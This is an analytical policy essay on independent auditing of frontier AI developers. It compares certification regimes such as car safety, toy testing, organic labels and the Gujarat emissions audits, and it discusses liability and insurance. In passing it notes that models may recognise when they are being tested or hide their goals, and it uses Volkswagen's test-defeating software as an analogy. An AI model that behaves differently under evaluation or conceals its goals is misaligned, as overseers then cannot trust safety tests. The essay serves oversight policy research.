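Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a more formal system with four levels of assurance in January 2026. The lowest level is a short audit with limited access, and the highest is continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon and think the highest levels need more research.

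In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much of this talk of auditing is premature. Auditors need a clear claim to check and an agreed way to check it. Companies rarely make such claims about losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled method for measuring that risk. Cotra would rather companies published their evidence, so that many people can argue about what it means and standards can develop.

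Outside evaluators may also be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic's private data and could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it left out, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

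## What separated the regimes that worked, and how frontier AI compares

A maker's safety claim was most reliable when someone independent was likely to repeat the test and the maker had a lot to lose if the claim was false. A measurable standard made it possible to repeat the test but achieved little alone. Frontier AI developers are easy to find and have a lot to lose, which makes them more like car companies than anonymous toy sellers. But there is no agreed test for the most serious risks, and the worst harms could cost more than any company could pay.

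### The cases side by side

| Case | Is the standard objective? | Can outsiders repeat the test? | Does harm appear soon and trace back to the maker? | Can authorities find the signer and make it pay? | Who pays the checker? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | Mostly | Yes | Often, but some defects stay hidden for years | Yes, though a supplier may go bankrupt | The government | Cars became much safer, but hidden defects still killed people |
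| Toys, US, since 2008 | Yes | Yes | Choking does, lead poisoning doesn't | Brands yes, parcel sellers rarely | The maker or importer | Recalls fell by over 80%, mostly before the government enforced most of the tests |
| Toys, Europe, known brands | Yes | Yes | As above | Yes | The maker, if it hires a laboratory | Probably safer than unbranded toys, but nobody has compared random samples |
| Toys, Europe, marketplace sellers | Yes | Yes | As above | Rarely | Usually nobody checks | 52% to 86% of the toys in test purchases were unsafe |
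| Organic fruit and vegetables | Partly | Only for residues | No | Usually | The farm | Fewer pesticide residues on average |
| Organic grain | Partly | Hardly | No | In America yes, abroad rarely | The seller | A few sellers passed off huge quantities of ordinary grain |
| Health apps | Rarely | Yes, but few people do | No | Easy to find, often unable to pay | Usually nobody checks | Most mental health apps claimed benefits, and very few offered evidence |
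| FDA software pilot | No | Not the appraisal | Depends on the product | Yes | The government | The FDA decided it still needed to review products |
| Energy Star before 2011 | Yes | Yes, but few people did | No | Real makers yes, fake ones no | Usually nobody checked | Investigators got the label for 15 of 20 invented products |
| TRUSTe seal | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Usually | The website | Sites with the seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
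| Gujarat audits, old system | Yes | Yes, but nobody did | No | Yes | The factory | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Yes | Yes, and engineers repeated 20% | No | Yes | A central fund | False readings fell by about 80% |
| Frontier AI | For some abilities, not for the gravest risks | On released models yes, on internal ones by invitation | Ordinary failures do, catastrophes may not | Yes, except for the largest harms | Charities, developers and governments | Too early to say |

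### What went with real safety

The most informative comparisons are between rows that share most features. The two Gujarat systems are the best pair because they had the same pollution limits and regulator. Independent payment and repeat checks together made the auditors far more honest.

In the European toy market, the biggest difference between known brands and marketplace sellers is that authorities can reach the brands. In organic food, the same seal covers lettuce and animal feed, but laboratories can learn something from residues on lettuce and very little from testing a shipload of soybeans.

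Label gaming was common even where a competent laboratory could measure compliance. Marketplace toys, Energy Star and the old Gujarat audits all had clear limits, but hardly anyone checked whether they were met, so the chance of getting caught stayed low.

Whether producers paid their own checkers mattered less than one might expect. Farms pay organic certifiers and toy companies pay laboratories, yet buyers still seem to learn something from those checks. The payment probably does the most damage when nobody oversees the checker, although the Gujarat experiment can't confirm this.

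How quickly harm appears may matter too, since the chemical industry's code seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

### Cases that do not fit

General Motors met nearly every condition in the table but was still very slow to recall its faulty ignition switch. The threat of a large loss gives managers little reason to act if they don't recognise a defect, or if they expect to have changed jobs before anyone else notices it.

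Volkswagen is a more awkward exception because its software was designed to defeat an exact and repeatable test. Outsiders need to test a product in conditions it cannot distinguish from normal use.

Organic fruit and vegetables did better than their row in the table would suggest. Perhaps most growers are honest, or they fear residue tests more than they need to, given how rare the tests are. The early fall in American toy recalls doesn't fit the table well either.

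A table like this can also make a weak pattern look conclusive. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only 12 historical cases. The conditions also tend to occur together. A famous brand has more money, stricter retailers and better laboratories than an anonymous seller, so it is hard to tell which of these makes its toys safer. Anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended and may be tempted to mark the failures harshly.

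The choice of cases is another problem, because researchers study scandals more than quiet successes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that the safety mark of UL, an American testing organisation, goes on 22 billion products a year, but few people study the lamps and toasters that never catch fire. The record is therefore better evidence of how labels fail than of how often they do.

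### Frontier AI, condition by condition

Developers can measure some things well, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request, but they have no agreed way to measure whether it could help invent a new weapon or is hiding its goals. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed AI inspectors, likens independent verification to a crash test. But a car fails a crash test if the force on the dummy's chest exceeds a set limit, and AI evaluators have no comparable limit for catastrophic risk.

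Anyone can query most released models, so outsiders can repeat many of a developer's tests cheaply, even without showing the developer the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. The encrypted questions and the encrypted model went into a secure computing environment that ran only code both sides had approved, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The questions came from a general safety test suite and did not test for catastrophic abilities, but the arrangement showed that developers don't have to refuse outside testing to keep their models confidential.

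Outside evaluators' access is much worse before release, when companies may already be using a model for their own research. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that these evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic are now an exception. More time and access would not solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

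**How soon harm appears.** Users quickly notice when a chatbot gives absurd advice, and they know which company made it. A terrorist who used a model to plan an attack might never reveal which one. Catastrophes may also be so rare that a company's clean record is weak evidence of its safety. A company with a 1% chance of causing one each year would have about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one.

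Frontier AI compares best on how easy it is to find whoever signed the certification. There are only a few leading developers, they have offices, executives and large investors, and lawmakers are giving them more duties. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have independent audits of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months.

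The small number of frontier AI developers makes it harder for the auditors they pay to be strict. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that auditors want to keep large clients, especially in concentrated markets. A toy-testing laboratory can replace a lost customer, but an AI auditor with five possible clients might not survive losing two. Companies do have some reason to choose a reputable auditor, since a certificate from one known to be lenient would carry little weight.

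### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 the same as one that would cost $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a company spends x on care, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would cause a loss L, the best choice for society is the x that minimises

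**x + p(x) × L**

But a company with assets y smaller than L can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x) × y instead and spends too little on precautions.

Here is an example with invented figures. An AI company has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance this year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. For $2 billion, it could halve that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm (0.5% of $1 trillion), so it is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its assets, so the precaution would save it only an expected $250 million (0.5% of $50 billion), and a company that cared only about money would skip it. The company would need at least $400 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

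Those figures assume that the company is liable whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so buying the precaution would remove its whole expected liability instead of half, and a company with $200 billion would then find it worth buying. This is why Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence. But to apply the rule to AI, a court has to know what proper care is, and experts don't yet agree on that for the gravest risks.

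In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubted that this is the industry's main problem. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors, and many start-ups could not. These finances date from mid-2025, and the younger companies may be able to pay more now. Trout concluded that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence probably distort decisions at least as much, and doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which took nuclear power as its model, had the opposite emphasis.

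Trout is probably right about a $20 billion accident, but $20 billion is 2% of the loss in the example above. A company's market value is also a poor guide to what it could pay, because its shares might be worth very little the day after a catastrophe.

Governments could require companies to carry insurance. Shavell showed that this works well if insurers can see how careful a company is and charge careless ones more. If they can't, it may make companies less careful, because a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds that financial requirements can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate but have few assets. An essay in Noema suggests punitive damages, but these can only help if courts award them for smaller accidents, while the company still has money. Safety regulation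 doesn't depend on the company's wealth, but the regulator has to know what to require. The lack of agreed tests therefore weakens these remedies as well as the original safety claims.

### Where the published proposals disagree

Several recent papers draw differing lessons for AI from other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite Europe's CE mark as evidence that makers' declarations and outside assessment can work well together, since authorities can spot-check products and order recalls. The test purchases of toys suggest that this works only for makers the authorities can reach.

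The two proposals also differ on what to inspect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses internally. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover one version of a system in one use, never a developer in general. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside check. Both proposals are probably partly right, since the FDA's pilot supports checking products and the Hugging Face break-in supports examining the whole company.

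Kalkar and colleagues propose compulsory fees that go into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the FDA still decides whether to approve their drugs. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a model yet because they think there is too little evidence. The Gujarat experiment is some evidence for the common fund. Insurance may become more attractive if insurers learn to measure how careful a developer is.

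*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's lemons argument to AI. It cites a survey of 56 venture capital professionals, of whom 73% thought responsible AI companies were likely to do better financially but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. If professional investors can't tell careful companies from careless ones, ordinary customers are unlikely to be able to.

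They also argue that voluntary disclosure penalizes honesty, since a company that documents its weaknesses helps competitors and people who want to sue it. California, for example, used OpenAI's own reports in its lawsuit. They propose an independent certificate that covers a system's benefits as well as its harms. That would be ambitious, because benefits are even harder to measure than safety, and a certificate that covers both could end up as vague as a website's trust seal.

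### Predictions that could prove false

The older cases suggest several predictions for frontier AI. These concern fairly common failures, so that people can test them without waiting for a catastrophe.

1. **Developers' claims will be most accurate where outsiders can repeat the test.** Evaluators could take 50 published claims about released models, such as how often they refuse harmful requests, and 50 about matters inside the company, such as how well it monitors its own AI agents. They would need special access to check the second group. If those claims hold up just as well, the prediction is wrong.
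2. **Voluntary labels with light checks will attract weaker companies.** Connecticut has created a pilot in which companies can volunteer for verification and then use the result to help defend themselves in civil cases. That should appeal most to companies that expect lawsuits. If the checks are light, applicants should have worse safety records before they apply than similar companies that stay out. Better records would count against the prediction.
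3. **Evaluators whom a fund assigns will report more failures than evaluators whom the developer chooses.** Both groups would have to test the same models with the same access. If their failure rates are about equal, the conflict of interest matters less in AI than it did in Gujarat.
4. **Scores on published safety tests will rise faster than scores on secret tests of the same behaviour.** Car makers strengthened the side of the car that the insurers' institute crashed. If AI developers make real improvements instead of training for the test, the two sets of scores should rise together.
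5. **Misleading safety claims will be more common among small companies that build on frontier models than among the developers of those models.** *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that a start-up offering AI legal help can serve thousands of people with few assets to pay for its mistakes. The prediction fails if random checks find that small companies' claims are at least as accurate.

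The second prediction is the easiest to get wrong. Careful companies might volunteer because they expect to pass, and a strict check would deter the others. Researchers should therefore record how many applicants the verifiers reject.

### Objections to the comparison

A toy on a shelf stays the same, but an AI model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions people give it, and its developer may update it next week. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit can become misleading within days. This is a good reason not to treat an AI certificate like a crash test result, but less of a reason to ignore the older cases, since organic farms and medical software change too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. Auditors would need continuous access to some of the developer's systems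 to notice those changes.

There may also be too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a policy framework from OpenAI relies on certified assessors and test methods that don't yet exist. Kalkar and colleagues also cite work suggesting that social ties between evaluators and developers' staff could give both groups the same blind spots.

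A shortage of auditors can ease once there is demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues point to product-testing laboratories, whose growth often depended on legal requirements. Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to inspect than the toy industry. But setting a deadline before there are enough auditors would encourage quick, superficial audits, so it makes sense to start with the few most advanced developers.

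An early standard could also lock in a bad test. Companies would train their models to pass it, and officials might leave it unchanged for years, as the CPSC has done with its limit for lead in paint. But doing without a fixed test has drawbacks too, as the FDA found when it appraised software companies. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating the questions evaluators can already answer reliably from those they can't, and adding requirements as methods improve. They would also let an evaluator report that the evidence is insufficient. A compulsory pass or fail would force evaluators to guess about the risks they understand least.

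The most damaging objection is that compulsory outside checks have often failed. Boeing's own employees did much of the approval work on the 737 MAX, which weakens the argument in a Fortune opinion piece (2026) that AI companies should face independent scrutiny because Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. PIP's certifier also missed the industrial silicone. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could try another, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, so Andersen could have lost both fees by auditing honestly.

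These failures are a strong argument against bad audits. In most of them, the company under inspection chose or paid the inspector, and nobody independent regularly repeated the work. Gujarat's old audits had the same faults, and correcting them made a large difference. Even good auditors can miss a determined fraud, though, and a certificate that people wrongly trust may be worse than none. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify. Unless the state settles that before 2028, developers may be able to shop around much as the banks did.
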